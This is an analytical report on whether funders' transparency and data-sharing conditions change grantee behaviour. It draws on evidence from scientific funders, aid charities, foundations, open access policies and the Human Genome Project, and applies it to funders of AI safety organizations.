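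A persistent identifier, such as a DOI, is a permanent reference that the repository keeps pointing at the data even if their web address changes. An ordinary link can stop working or lead somewhere else. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, which covers papers funded by a group of US centres for research on ageing, describes an article that gave a website as the source of its code. The domain had since expired and now led to an advertisement with lewd images. At least nine articles cited the same site. Across the sample, the researchers could confirm that data were available in 63% of the cases where authors had declared them open, and code in 81%.

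Data and code can be in a repository, with an identifier, and still be unusable. ASAP's staff check every draft for missing deposits but don't try to run the code. Hussey cites another study, in which researchers could exactly reproduce the results of only one of 12 psychology articles that had earned an open-data badge. The surest test is therefore to have an outsider try to use the disclosure, for example by reproducing one result from the posted files.

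A funder needn't do this for every grant. In the example with the $100,000 holdback, the group had reason to clean up its files once the funder had a 0.29 chance of catching a useless folder. A funder could reach that chance by picking three grants in ten at random and paying someone to rerun a result from each, as long as it withheld the money when the files were useless. Some honest groups would fail too, because documenting code for strangers takes skill. The funder should tell them what is missing and let them try again before it withholds any money. A group that had posted useless files on purpose would get the same second chance, but it would have to do the work it had tried to avoid.

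## Charities, aid groups and think tanks: the record outside science

Most AI safety organizations are non-profits funded largely by grants, so charities may resemble them more closely than university scientists do. But the evidence on charities is much thinner. Governments have made transparency a condition of grants to aid groups, but they don't appear to have published the share of grantees that met it, and private foundations have published even less about their conditions. The best statistical studies of charities' openness concern accounting law and tax returns, where the state, rather than a funder, requires disclosure.

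### Aid groups published when their donor required it

The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), launched in 2008, maintains a standard format for publishing data on aid projects. An entry can include a project's purpose, location, budget and results, and the organizations that fund it and carry it out. If everyone uses the format, software can in principle trace money from a government through a large charity to a small local one.

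In March 2011 Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) announced that charities funded through its main grant schemes would have to publish in this format. DFID's *2010 to 2015 government policy* told grantees to start publishing within six months of receiving money and to update their data at least every quarter. DFID also helped pay for free technical support from Bond, the membership body for British aid charities.

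By October 2013, 125 international charities had begun publishing to the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), according to the Center for Global Development's *Why Are US INGOs MIA from IATI?* (2013). The vast majority were British and only six were American, although many of the world's largest aid charities are based in the United States. The US government's aid agency did not require charities to publish. American charities complained about the cost and worried that publishing could endanger their staff, but British charities worked in many of the same places.

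This comparison suggests that very few charities will publish unless a donor makes them. It can't separate the effect of the requirement from that of the free support or the British government's long campaign for openness in aid. The pattern was still visible twelve years later. ICVA's *Publish Once, Use Often* (2025), a report for a global network of humanitarian charities, found that 1,075 non-governmental organizations had published at some point. Of these, 43% were in Belgium, the Netherlands or the UK, where donors require it. But over a third were in the Global South, where local groups told ICVA they hoped publishing would attract funding. For them, the benefit B in the earlier model may have been enough reason to publish without a requirement.

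These figures count the organizations that published but not how many should have, so they aren't compliance rates and can't be compared with the 75% compliance that NIH reached before it delayed any grant money.

The British government may also stop payments to a charity until its data comply, according to UK Aid Match's *IATI Guidebook 2026* (2026), written for charities in a scheme that matches public donations with government funds. But payments won't stop if the charity passes money to a local partner that publishes nothing. In DFID's *Civil Society Partnership Review* (2016), the government had said it wanted the requirement to apply to every organization down the funding chain. ICVA reports that there is still little public data on who receives humanitarian money after the first recipient. An AI funder that gives through regranting organizations would likewise be unable to track its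 money past the regranters unless its condition covered the final recipients.

### The data were patchy, and hardly anyone used them

Five years after announcing the requirement, DFID admitted that charities' data varied in quality and completeness, which could make it hard to use. IATI's *Following the money* quotes DFID's plan to hold grantees to a minimum standard by the end of 2017.

The problem seems to persist. Of ICVA's members that publish, 60% update their data once a year or less, and only 35% at least quarterly. Not all of them have British grants, so those that update less than quarterly aren't necessarily breaking DFID's rule. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies had published 32,159 activities and Oxfam GB 3,812, but Norwegian People's Aid had published nine and the War Child Alliance four. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because organizations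 differ in size and in how they divide up their work. Still, ICVA suspects that the charities with very few entries either publish only what their contracts demand or lump many projects together.

ICVA's consultants also interviewed staff at 21 international and local organizations. They concluded that most international charities disclose only the activities they have to. None of the 21 had received meaningful feedback on its data, and none had used another international charity's data to coordinate work or decide on funding. This small sample isn't representative, but it does explain why the data stay poor, since errors go unreported when nobody reads the entries.

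Few people read the information, even though local charities told the interviewers that they badly wanted to know what the international ones were doing. They wanted to find funding, avoid duplication and hold the larger organizations to account. But they found the websites too complicated, and often available only in English or another dominant language. In Bangladesh and Nigeria, local groups were collecting much the same information by hand. *Transparency in UK aid*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, found that the information DFID published had mainly reached experts in the UK, and that DFID hadn't properly understood who its readers were or what they needed.

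Open access to medical papers did better. Bryan and Ozcan found that companies cited the newly free papers in their patents, and these companies already knew how to read them. A funder that wants AI safety groups to publish their evaluation logs should probably first ask a regulator or a rival research group what it could use.

The Dutch foreign ministry tried another approach, using the published data itself in place of grantees' written progress reports. It began in 2016 with a group of partnerships that ran until 2020. This is a clever design because it removes one chore when it adds another, and because a grantee that publishes wrong data has in effect sent its funder a bad report. The ministry had also paid for two and a half years of training beforehand.

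Kleef and Koopman (2017), in *Be the data you want to see in the world*, describe what this was like for Dutch charities, drawing on their work with the sector and accounts from staff at 57 organizations. At first, most organizations "just want to comply", and their only real reader is the donor. Many that reported results gave only counts of their activities, such as the number of people trained in computer skills, not whether the training had helped anyone.

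Some charities gained much more. Cordaid put nearly all its projects on its website and had to train staff to describe them without jargon. It then found it could use the same data to assemble funding proposals. But Cordaid began this work in 2011 and launched the website in 2013, well before the ministry changed its reporting rules, so its success is weak evidence of what a requirement can do for a reluctant charity.

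Charities told ICVA that the ministry still uses its dashboard mostly to check compliance and rarely to look for ways its partners could work together. Even checking takes a lot of staff time. In a presentation, *Network data and how to make it work* (IATI, 2023), the ministry said feedback, support and use improve data, but called its personal support for partners "labour intensive". It was testing software to send corrections automatically.

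### Foundations require open licences but don't report compliance

Several large American foundations require grantees to publish their work under an open licence, which lets anyone copy, translate and adapt it if they credit the author. The Hewlett Foundation's *Hewlett Open Licensing Toolkit* (2020) says the foundation has generally required this since 2014 for the final reports, videos and other materials that grantees produce with project grants. The Ford Foundation adopted a similar rule for its project grants. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the licences, says the Gates Foundation and the Vancouver Foundation have also made open licences their default.

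No one appears to have published a count of how many grantees complied. This is surprising, because a licence is normally printed on the document and one person could check a hundred reports in a day or two. According to a Creative Commons wiki page, Harvard's Berkman Center evaluated foundations' licensing policies, but the center last updated that work in February 2011, before Hewlett's broader rule existed. The nearest thing to evidence about grantees is the Hewlett Foundation's remark that those new to open licences found them attractive in some ways and intimidating in others.

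Even full compliance with an open-licence requirement would do little for transparency. An open licence lets readers reuse documents the grantee has chosen to release, but it doesn't make the grantee release anything it would rather withhold. The requirement is closer to an open-access rule than to a data-sharing rule, and is probably easier to satisfy than either.

Hewlett's exemption matters more for AI. The rule doesn't apply to general operating support, the unrestricted money that supporters of trust-based philanthropy want funders to give. This is understandable, since a funder that pays part of an organization's running costs can hardly claim a say over every document it produces. But a funder that exempts unrestricted grants and also prefers to make them will place no disclosure condition on the organizations it trusts most, which may also receive the largest sums.

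Foundations have been cautious about penalties too. *Funder Data-sharing Policies* (Wykstra, 2017), a review commissioned by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, compared 27 public and private funders and found that 21 required a data management plan and 19 said that data should go into a publicly accessible repository. Wykstra advised the foundation to pay for preparing data, but on enforcement suggested only that it "consider mentioning" that compliance might affect future funding. The review counted funders' written policies, and the trial audits showed that what grantees do can differ greatly from such policies.

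### Charities that depend on subsidies keep better accounts

If the earlier model is right, a charity that depends heavily on one source of money should take more care over the rules that matter to that source. The most direct test comes from Belgium, where a 2002 legal reform required large non-profits to keep double-entry accounts and publish them, which few had needed to do before. Verbruggen (2011), in *Nonprofit Organizations*, examined the accounts that 895 large organizations had made public by August 2007.

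She scored each set of accounts on 19 tests, such as whether the organization had filed on time, attached the auditor's report and got its sums right. The average score was fairly high, at 14.6, but about a third of the accounts contained at least one arithmetical or logical error, and 39% didn't explain the organization's accounting policies. The authorities checked only that an organization had filed its accounts, so each organization could decide how much care to put into their quality.

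Organizations that got more of their income from government subsidies scored higher, after allowing for size, debt and other factors. The effect was statistically clear but small. Complete reliance on subsidies, compared with none, was associated with about 0.8 more points out of 19, while having an external auditor was associated with 1.3. Organizations with more debt also scored higher, presumably because banks read accounts before they lend. Reliance on public donations made no significant difference. Verbruggen suggests that ordinary donors had little interest in raw balance sheets.

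This fits the idea that organizations comply more when they depend on a funder, provided the funder is likely to look at their accounts. In that respect, an AI safety group with one expert funder is more like a Belgian charity with a bank loan than a charity with a thousand small donors. But the study compares different organizations at one point in time, so it can't show that subsidies caused the better accounts. Governments may prefer to subsidize well-run organizations. Some heavily subsidized fields also had their own accounting rules before the reform, so they may have had more practice. No funder in the study made its money formally conditional on a good score.

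In another chapter of the same thesis, Verbruggen found that non-profits adjusted their accounts, to a limited extent, to report a result closer to zero profit. Heavily subsidized ones did this more in some circumstances. A plausible motive is that a large surplus makes a charity look as if it doesn't need its subsidy. Dependence on subsidies may therefore make a charity more careful about the form of its accounts but also give it a reason to adjust the figures.

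### What happened to a number that donors watched

American donors and charity raters have long judged charities by how little they spend on fundraising. They take the figure from Form 990, the annual tax return that most larger US charities must file and make public. Here too the law requires disclosure, but the pressure to keep fundraising costs low comes from donors, which makes the example relevant to funders.

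Many charities report that raising money costs them nothing. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* found this on the returns of 37% of non-profits that had received at least $50,000 in contributions. The Scripps Howard News Service later counted 15,389 such organizations, or 41% of those with budgets of $1 million or more, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Some of them may be telling the truth, for example because they live on fees or a few unsolicited gifts, so these counts don't show how many returns are wrong.

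Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006), in *Misreporting Fundraising*, looked only at charities that had certainly paid for fundraising. Some states make professional telemarketing firms report how much they raise for each charity and how much they keep. The firms often keep a large share, and in New York they kept 73 cents of every dollar between 1994 and 2001. The researchers matched such reports from eight states to 4,063 tax returns from 1,382 non-profits. Of these returns, 16% reported no fundraising costs and another 20% appeared to report too little.

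They give an example of how much this can raise the share of spending that a charity reports as going to programmes. A charity raises $100,000 and spends $60,000 of it on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. A telemarketing firm then raises another $25,000 for the charity, keeps $18,750 as its fee and hands over $6,250, which the charity also spends on programmes. Under the rules, the charity should report the full $25,000 as income and the fee as a fundraising cost, so programmes make up 58% of its spending. If it reports only the $6,250 it received, the figure rises to 69%.

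The study only partly supports the view that charities cheat because donors watch this number. Small organizations and those with less accounting expertise were more likely to report only the net sum, and audited organizations were 34 percentage points more likely to report correctly. Organizations with the most expensive telemarketing deals, which had the most to hide, were no more likely to get it wrong. Keating and colleagues therefore mostly blame a lack of skill. But they also cite an earlier study which found that charities were more likely to report zero when donations or managers' pay depended more on the spending ratios. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* describes research that attributed the problems to a combination of misunderstood rules, weak accounting and bad incentives.

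Both explanations may be true of the same charity. An inexperienced bookkeeper makes a mistake that flatters the charity, so nobody there has a reason to question it. A funder of AI safety could cause the same problem by asking every grantee for a single figure, such as the share of its evaluations it has published. A grantee could raise that share by splitting one harmless evaluation into five and publishing them all.

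The researchers could detect the errors because another party had separately reported the same payments. No authority was comparing the two sets of records. AI funders could cheaply create a similar check by publishing their own grants and requiring grantees to publish their income, so that anyone could compare them.

### Seals, star ratings and organizations that volunteer

Charities can also disclose information without a grant condition. Candid, a US non-profit that runs a large public database of charities, awards transparency seals from bronze to platinum to charities that apply and add information to their profiles, with more required at each level. Transparify gives think tanks up to five stars, whether or not they ask to be rated, based on how fully their websites disclose who funds them and how much each funder gives.

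Transparify's approach may suit AI policy groups well, because they resemble think tanks and a donor list takes little work to produce. Transparify contacts think tanks about their scores, which gives the less open ones a chance to improve. Scores rose over its first few years, but there was no comparison group of similar, unrated think tanks, so it is hard to know how many would have published their donors anyway. The ratings also cover only funding, so a think tank can earn five stars while its research methods remain unclear.

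The larger difficulty with seals is that better-run organizations may be the ones that choose to disclose. Harris and Neely, in *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency*, found that charities with stronger governance were more likely to earn a seal, and that those with seals later received more donations. Donors may have rewarded the openness, or they may equally have been giving to well-managed charities that would have grown without a seal.

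Much of the other evidence has the same weakness. About two-thirds of ICVA's large members publish aid data, but few of its other members do. Kleef and Koopman describe most of the early Dutch publishers as small and technically skilled. In Belgium, charities kept better accounts if they belonged to a larger group or had another organization on their board. In each case, the more open organizations had staff, skills or advisers that the others lacked. A funder therefore can't assume that forcing the others to disclose would make them equally good.

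Selection of this kind is still useful to a funder choosing whom to support. If competent groups find it easy to publish their donors, methods and failures, a group's record of disclosure is evidence of competence, but only while disclosure is voluntary. Once every grantee must publish a donor list, readers can still see who funds each group, but they can no longer tell from the list which groups wanted to be open. A funder could keep some of that information by requiring a modest minimum and noting which groups exceed it. ICVA recommends something similar for aid, with advantages in procurement for charities that publish substantially all their work, though no donor appears to have tested whether this produces more disclosure than a requirement does.

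## Did people outside the grants change too?

A funder that pays for only a small part of a field can make the whole field more open only if the people it doesn't fund change too. Harnad predicted in 2016 that a good mandate could spread to such people. Scientists outside the big funders' grants have become more open since then, but it is hard to show that the funders' conditions contributed much to the change.

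### How a condition could spread

A condition could reach people it doesn't bind in four ways:

- Through shared infrastructure, when a funder pays for an archive so that its grantees can comply, and everybody else can use it too.
- Through intermediaries such as journals and universities, which may change their rules for all authors because of what some funders demand.
- Through co-authors and staff, who learn a habit on one project and take it to the next. The Gates Foundation, for example, applies its open access policy to research it funded "in whole or in part", so one funded author can bring several others under the rule.
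- Through other funders, which may copy the condition or come under pressure to adopt it.

Spillover makes a condition's effect hard to measure, because researchers usually compare grantees with non-grantees and assume the condition doesn't affect the non-grantees. Suppose 40% of papers in both groups are free to read. Over the next five years, general trends add 10 percentage points for both groups, the condition adds another 20 for grantees, and spillover adds 8 for non-grantees. Grantees reach 70% and non-grantees 58%. A researcher who subtracts the non-grantees' rise from the grantees' gets 30 − 18 = 12 points instead of the true 20, and misses the effect on non-grantees. If spillover had added 20 points for non-grantees, the result would have been zero, the same as for a condition that did nothing.

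Data on the non-grantees alone can't separate the 8 points of spillover from the 10 points of general trend. Bryan and Ozcan's patent study has the same problem. Its estimate would be too low if NIH's rule had also helped make papers that NIH didn't fund open access.

### Papers of every kind became more open after 2020

Céspedes and colleagues examined 28.8 million papers published since 2009. About 5.3 million acknowledged money from at least one of 36 selected funders, 13.1 million acknowledged only other funders, and 10.3 million reported no funding. Until 2020, about three-quarters of articles were closed to readers without a subscription. Openness then jumped in every broad discipline and rose in all three groups. Papers funded by the 36 funders were more open than those funded only by others in every domain except the arts and humanities.

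Plan S is the obvious candidate for a cause. It is an open access policy announced in 2018 by cOAlition S, a group of mainly European funders. From 2021, its members began to require that papers be free to read as soon as they were published. Authors could publish in a fully open journal or immediately deposit the accepted manuscript in an archive. For a few years, they could also use a subscription journal covered by a deal meant to make it open. Of the 36 funders, 25 had signed up.

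The timing doesn't fit well with Céspedes and colleagues' claim that the start of Plan S was a turning point, even for authors without funding. The jump came in 2020, a year before the first policies took effect, and many of those policies covered only new grants, which take years to produce papers. The rise among the 36 funders also seems to have reversed in 2022 and 2023, when more of their papers should have come under the new rules. Late deposits may explain some of that dip.

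The pandemic fits the timing of the rise better. Publishers temporarily opened many papers during it, but this can't explain much of the lasting rise, because Céspedes and colleagues recorded whether each paper was free in 2025, and any that publishers had closed again by then would count as closed. The pandemic may also have persuaded scientists that fast, free access mattered, but these data can't test that.

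The third possible explanation is deals in which a university, or a group of universities, pays a publisher one sum for both reading and publishing, so that its researchers can make their papers free without paying a fee themselves. Such deals were spreading before Plan S, and they probably explain much of the growth in paid open access. They explain less of the growth among authors who reported no funding, which included more papers deposited in free archives. We would expect this pattern if shared infrastructure helps people who can't pay, but it doesn't test that explanation.

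In a 2013 survey of more than 1,600 life scientists, summarized by The Living Library, respondents thought that data archives, journals' online supplements and funders' requirements had all done a lot to encourage data sharing. But these were only their impressions, and people don't always use the infrastructure a funder builds, as Canada's nearly empty archive of medical papers shows.

The choice of publisher also seems to matter a lot. For three Brazilian funders, 41–47% of papers in journals owned by seven large publishers were free to read, compared with 70–71% of papers published elsewhere. Each funder's policy was the same for both groups. Authors chose their journals, so the gap isn't due only to the publishers, but it is much larger than most of the effects researchers have attributed to funders.

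### What Plan S added

In 2024 cOAlition S published an evaluation that tried to estimate what would have happened without Plan S. It commissioned the work from a consultancy after a tender, using European Union money (cOAlition S, 2024). The result was unflattering, which is some reassurance that the evaluators were independent.

de Castro, Herb and colleagues (2024), in *Galvanising the Open Access Community*, used a method called difference-in-differences, which is the subtraction in the invented example above. They took five Plan S funders, from Austria, the Netherlands, Poland, the UK and the US, and measured how the chance that a funded paper was open changed between 2015–2020 and the period from each funder's adoption of Plan S to 2023. They then subtracted the change for other funders. If openness rose by 8 points among Plan S funders and by 10 points elsewhere, for instance, the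 estimated effect would be −2 points, even though Plan S papers had become more open.

The evaluators compared the Plan S funders with two other groups. One was national funders in Chile, China and New Zealand, where Plan S should have had almost no influence. The other was funders in Germany, Flanders and the US that hadn't joined Plan S but had similar policies. The evaluators expected this second group to fall between the Plan S funders and the first group, but openness grew more slowly among the Plan S funders than in either group.

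The most convincing explanation is that the Plan S funders had little room to improve. Most of them already had open access rates above 80%, and it is harder to go from 85% to 90% than from 45% to 50%. Poland's National Science Centre was the exception, since 42.3% of its papers had been closed. That share fell to 25%, and its gains exceeded those of all three distant funders. This is the best evidence in the evaluation that Plan S worked, but it comes from only one of the five funders.

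Spillover could also have hidden an effect. The evaluators mention "contagion" among researchers who move between countries, and concede that even the distant funders may have been influenced somewhat. I do not expect this to matter much for Chinese papers.

A bigger problem is that one large funder dominates each group, so the pooled results mostly compare Britain with China and Britain with Germany. Britain's main public funder didn't adopt its Plan S policy until April 2022, which left only 21 months of papers to study. The evaluators recommend repeating the analysis in five or ten years. For now, their results don't rule out a useful effect, but they don't support the idea that Plan S caused the worldwide rise either.

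### Growth where the funders didn't want it

The clearest change was in hybrid journals, where open papers grew faster among Plan S funders than among the distant funders. Pulse49's *Plan S* (2024), a summary from the evaluators' company, concludes that there was progress, "but not in the way originally intended". The funders had wanted to get rid of paywalls, but most of the growth came in journals that still had them.

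The deals between universities and publishers are probably responsible. The funders accepted them as a temporary step towards fully open journals. But de Castro and colleagues cite a British review which found that, at the current pace, the very large commercial publishers would need 70 years to complete the change. Earlier research had found that the deals mostly replaced free copies in archives with paid open access in journals, without making more papers open overall. Readers got those papers sooner, but the deals favoured large publishers and richer universities.

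Still, these deals can spread the effects of a grant condition to researchers outside the grants. Before them, a university often had money for publication fees only if a particular funder had provided it. A deal typically covers the university's other researchers too, including many in the humanities and social sciences who had never had a grant that paid such fees. It is unclear how far Plan S caused the deals. Representatives of the library groups that negotiate them told the evaluators that Plan S had "brought publishers to the negotiating table". But one big publisher had signed its first such deal by 2015. Hybrid publishing also grew more for Germany's main research funder, which never joined Plan S, than for any of the five Plan S funders, because German universities had negotiated large deals of their own.

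cOAlition S said it would stop paying for the deals after 2024. De Castro and colleagues expect them to survive anyway, since in many countries universities pay for them directly and researchers like them. A funder that encourages an intermediary to change may therefore be unable to reverse the change later.

Many British universities also borrowed a more useful part of Plan S, whose funders had told authors to keep the right to deposit their accepted manuscripts immediately, whatever the journal preferred. The universities' similar policies can protect researchers who have no Plan S grant. People interviewed by the evaluators said Plan S was a major reason for these policies. Because the universities copied a specific and unusual idea, this is better evidence of influence than two trends that happen to rise together.

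### How journals responded to Gates and NIH

The Gates Foundation's open access policy is a more direct test of whether a funder can change a journal's rules. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Gates Foundation Require Open Access Publishing of Research* reports that the foundation funded 2,802 articles in 2012 and 2013, 30% of which appeared in open access journals. The policy took effect in 2015, but for the first two years publishers could still keep papers closed for up to 12 months. When that period ended, grantees could no longer publish in *Nature*, *Science*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* or the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Techdirt's *The Gates Foundation Emerges As A Leader In The Fight*, which cites a news story in *Nature*.

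The Gates Foundation made no exceptions. This was a limited burden on its grantees because, according to the foundation, about 90% of their articles were already going to journals that complied. At the 2012–13 rate, the other 10% would have been about 140 papers a year, a tiny share of medical research. But the journals that didn't comply compete for the kind of prominent paper that a rich global health funder supports.

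The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave way within weeks. In February 2017 it said it would let Gates-funded authors use the open licence that the foundation required, Price (2017) reports in *Open Access Publishing/Scholarly Communication*. The arrangement covered *Science* and four sister journals from January 2017 to June 2018, according to the Gates Foundation's *AAAS Gates Joint Report Summary*.

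This is good evidence that a funder can change a famous journal's policy for the authors it funds, but not that it can change the policy for everyone. The publisher made an exception for Gates-funded authors, so a scientist without Gates money gained nothing unless a co-author had some. An intermediary can often satisfy a funder by making such an exception, which is usually easier than changing the general rule.

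Journals could also have responded to funders' requirements by rejecting their grantees' papers. Before NIH began requiring free copies in 2008, the main American publishers' association warned that they would damage its members' business. In *Mandating Access*, Staudt (2017) compared where NIH-funded articles and similar articles without NIH funding appeared between 2003 and 2013. He found no sign of discrimination across subscription journals as a whole, and NIH-funded articles became up to 3 percentage points more likely to appear in them. There were weak signs that *Science* and *Nature* published fewer NIH-funded papers than earlier trends predicted, but these depended on the statistical model.

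Staudt suggests that authors who cared about openness no longer had to choose an open journal, because NIH's archive would make their paper free wherever they published it. He estimates that this moved about 5,000 to 15,000 papers from open journals to subscription journals over five years, so an open access rule may have taken some business from fully open journals. Weak enforcement may also partly explain the lack of retaliation, since NIH didn't start delaying grants until 2013, the last year he studied.

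### The Bermuda Principles and the company that ignored them

The most famous data-sharing rule that spread came from the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to coordinate the project. They agreed that laboratories should post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters as soon as possible, preferably every day, instead of waiting to publish a paper.

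*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied a small worm and had long shared unpublished data to avoid duplicating work. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed doing the same for the human genome. Wellcome made this existing habit a condition of its sequencing grants that year, and NIH put a softer version, "as rapidly as possible", into its own grants.

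Wellcome and NIH together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, but laboratories in Germany, Japan and France had other funders. The German research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months' privileged access to new data. In March 1997 two senior American officials wrote to the ministry that Germany would not really be taking part in the project if the ministry kept this restriction. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had lifted the restriction for the sequencing laboratories, but it kept it for its other genome laboratories until 2004. The ministry later explained that it had mainly wanted to keep German scientists as equal members.

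In 1998 American and British officials sent a letter to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a leading Japanese genome scientist, complaining that most of Japan's sequencing centres weren't releasing data quickly and that their funder held up finished data for review. The funder never adopted the principles in writing, but it allowed its scientists to follow them in place of its own rules. China was admitted in 1999 on condition that it complied. None of these governments depended on Wellcome or NIH for money, but they could lose their place in one of the most exciting projects in biology. The two funders could make that threat because they were able to finish the work without these countries.

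The habit of sharing data immediately also spread through personal contact. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, had worked in Sulston's laboratory as a young researcher. He threatened to turn down a grant worth about $12 million unless the ministry let him publish his data immediately. Francis Collins, who ran NIH's genome centre, first encountered the demand for immediate sharing when he discussed a collaboration with Sulston. He was "taken aback" but later came round to it.

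Scientists accepted the principle more widely than they followed it. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months, and even Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories sometimes missed the daily target. Participants at a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale extended the approach to other large biological projects, but they asked for rapid rather than daily release and relied mostly on peer pressure. Maxson Jones and colleagues think this flexibility helped the principles survive. It also means that a list of projects endorsing them would exaggerate how much behaviour changed.

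In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome faster than the public project and sell access to it. He offered to release data every three months. When the public project's supporters objected, he replied, "We do not have to release the data at all," as quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Celera never made the quarterly releases, and most users needed an expensive subscription to see more than a small part of its sequence. Meanwhile, it used the public project's data in its own version of the genome.

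Celera took no money from the public funders and didn't need a place in their project, so the funders had nothing to withhold from it. A frontier lab may be in much the same position. The rule even helped Celera by giving it daily access to the public project's work. In response to Celera, Wellcome increased its funding, and the public project moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003.

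Unlike Celera, the drug company Merck chose openness, and no grant condition required it to. In 1994, before the Bermuda meeting, Merck announced that it would pay for Waterston's team to identify fragments of human genes and put them in a public database within 48 hours. By August 1995 the team had released about 163,000 sequences. Openness served Merck's own interests because it feared that rivals would patent large numbers of genes whose function nobody understood, and publishing the fragments made such patents harder to get.

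Openness seems to have made the data more useful. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the economist Heidi Williams compared genes first sequenced under the Bermuda Principles with genes that had been subject to Celera's restrictions. Scientists cited the openly released genes 20–30% more, and developers produced more diagnostic tests based on them. This is evidence that the condition was valuable, but not that it changed the behavior of people outside the grants.

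### Which routes have causal evidence

Pressure on other funders has the best support, because letters and the German ministry's own explanation link the pressure to the change. But the ministry was responding to a threat of exclusion, not freely copying a good idea. The evidence for voluntary copying is weaker. According to Céspedes and colleagues, the number of funders and research organizations with open access policies had reached 148 by September 2025, but the increase doesn't show who copied whom. Plan S's evaluators also point out that it failed to win over more funders in Asia and Latin America.

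Among intermediaries, the Gates agreement got a journal to change, but only for Gates grantees. University deals did reach authors outside the grants, but funders were only one of the forces behind those deals. For shared infrastructure, the evidence is little more than timing, as unfunded authors deposited more papers while archives and funders' rules spread. For co-authors and staff, the evidence is a few good stories from genetics, told by people who were already sympathetic to the idea.

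Researchers could test the last two routes better than they have. To see whether habits spread through co-authorship, they could study scientists who had never had a grant from a particular funder, comparing those who had recently written a paper with one of its grantees to similar scientists who hadn't. If the first group started to deposit more of the papers they wrote without any grantee, and only after the condition took effect, habits probably spread this way. A similar comparison could show whether scientists make more of their work openly available when their university gains an archive that a funder paid for.

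## AI safety organizations: what their funders require and what would work

Because spillover is so uncertain, a funder can most reliably influence its own grantees. In AI safety, a handful of funders support most of the grantees. Manifund's figures for 2025 total about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 54%, largely because the OpenAI Foundation has begun to give and Longview expects to give much more.

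One way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. This gives the number of equally large funders that would make the field just as concentrated. The result is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. Both numbers are rough, partly because Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

The funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, until this year SFF's only donor, is paying for the rest. Both also back Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform. Each funder has its own evaluators, so a group that Coefficient rejects may still succeed at SFF. But Moskovitz and Tallinn could introduce the same disclosure condition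 at all three.

Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could hurt a grantee's main funder and its other potential funders at the same time.

### Could a grantee find a less demanding funder?

The largest grantees probably couldn't replace Coefficient's money with grants from other funders. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, though this may be one year's share of its two-year grant of more than $70 million. SFF's main round, which supports 115 projects, totals less than twice that $36 million.

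A group that needs $1 million has better chances, since SFF's average recommendation was about $550,000. But much of the other money isn't open to applicants, because Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and several others mostly choose grantees themselves. Excluding Coefficient, the funders that Manifund lists as taking general applications account for about $142 million of expected giving in 2026, a sixth of the total. Few new donors have appeared either. In July, Manifund observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

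Individual grantees can most easily leave a funder whose conditions they dislike. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, also offers grants of up to $20,000 and takes five days on average to decide. Coefficient supports BlueDot, though, so it could ask BlueDot to apply the same condition to its own grantees. If Coefficient didn't do this, a strict condition would probably bind its largest grantees and drive away some of its smallest. EA Funds was worried about the same kind of people when it made public reports optional.

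A group could also seek funding from a frontier lab. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers of Britain's pooled fund, in which a government institute acts as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. A direct contract with a company has no such intermediary, and the company may want less disclosure.

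Some people want grantees to have more funders to choose from. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the objection that AI safety already has several funders, such as Longview and SFF. A second funder of Coefficient's size would protect grantees from one organization's mistakes, but grantees could also refuse disclosure more easily unless the two funders agreed on common terms.

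Dependence on a funder can also discourage disclosure. Suppose the invented group that needs $30,000 to clean up its files has a failed evaluation in them. The group thinks that admitting the failure would raise its chance of losing a $1 million renewal by 5 percentage points, which adds $50,000 to the expected cost of disclosing and brings it to $80,000. If the funder holds back $100,000 and has a 0.7 chance of catching a useless folder, posting one has an expected cost of $71,000 ($1,000 + 0.7 × $100,000). So the group posts the useless folder. If it had nothing to hide, it would have disclosed its files, because doing so would have cost only $30,000.

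Grantees have some reason to worry about what their funders read. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the researcher's public statements. This may make other grantees cautious, even though it had nothing to do with reporting a failed experiment.

### The conditions that exist

The most demanding public terms come from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which is one of several funders behind a call for research on multi-agent safety, or how AI systems behave when they interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* requires grantees to release their work within three months of creating it, under licences that let anyone reuse it. Code must use the Apache 2.0 licence, and other work, such as reports, must use a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0). Grantees must also make data free and easy to find with a search engine, subject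 to privacy law, and they can't apply for patents.

These terms improve on a general promise of openness because they name the licences and set a deadline. But they don't name a repository, so a grantee could comply by posting its work on a personal website that disappears two years later. They also don't mention a compliance check or a holdback. Because they include no exception for dangerous results, a group that discovered how to make AI agents collude against their users would have three months to publish the code.

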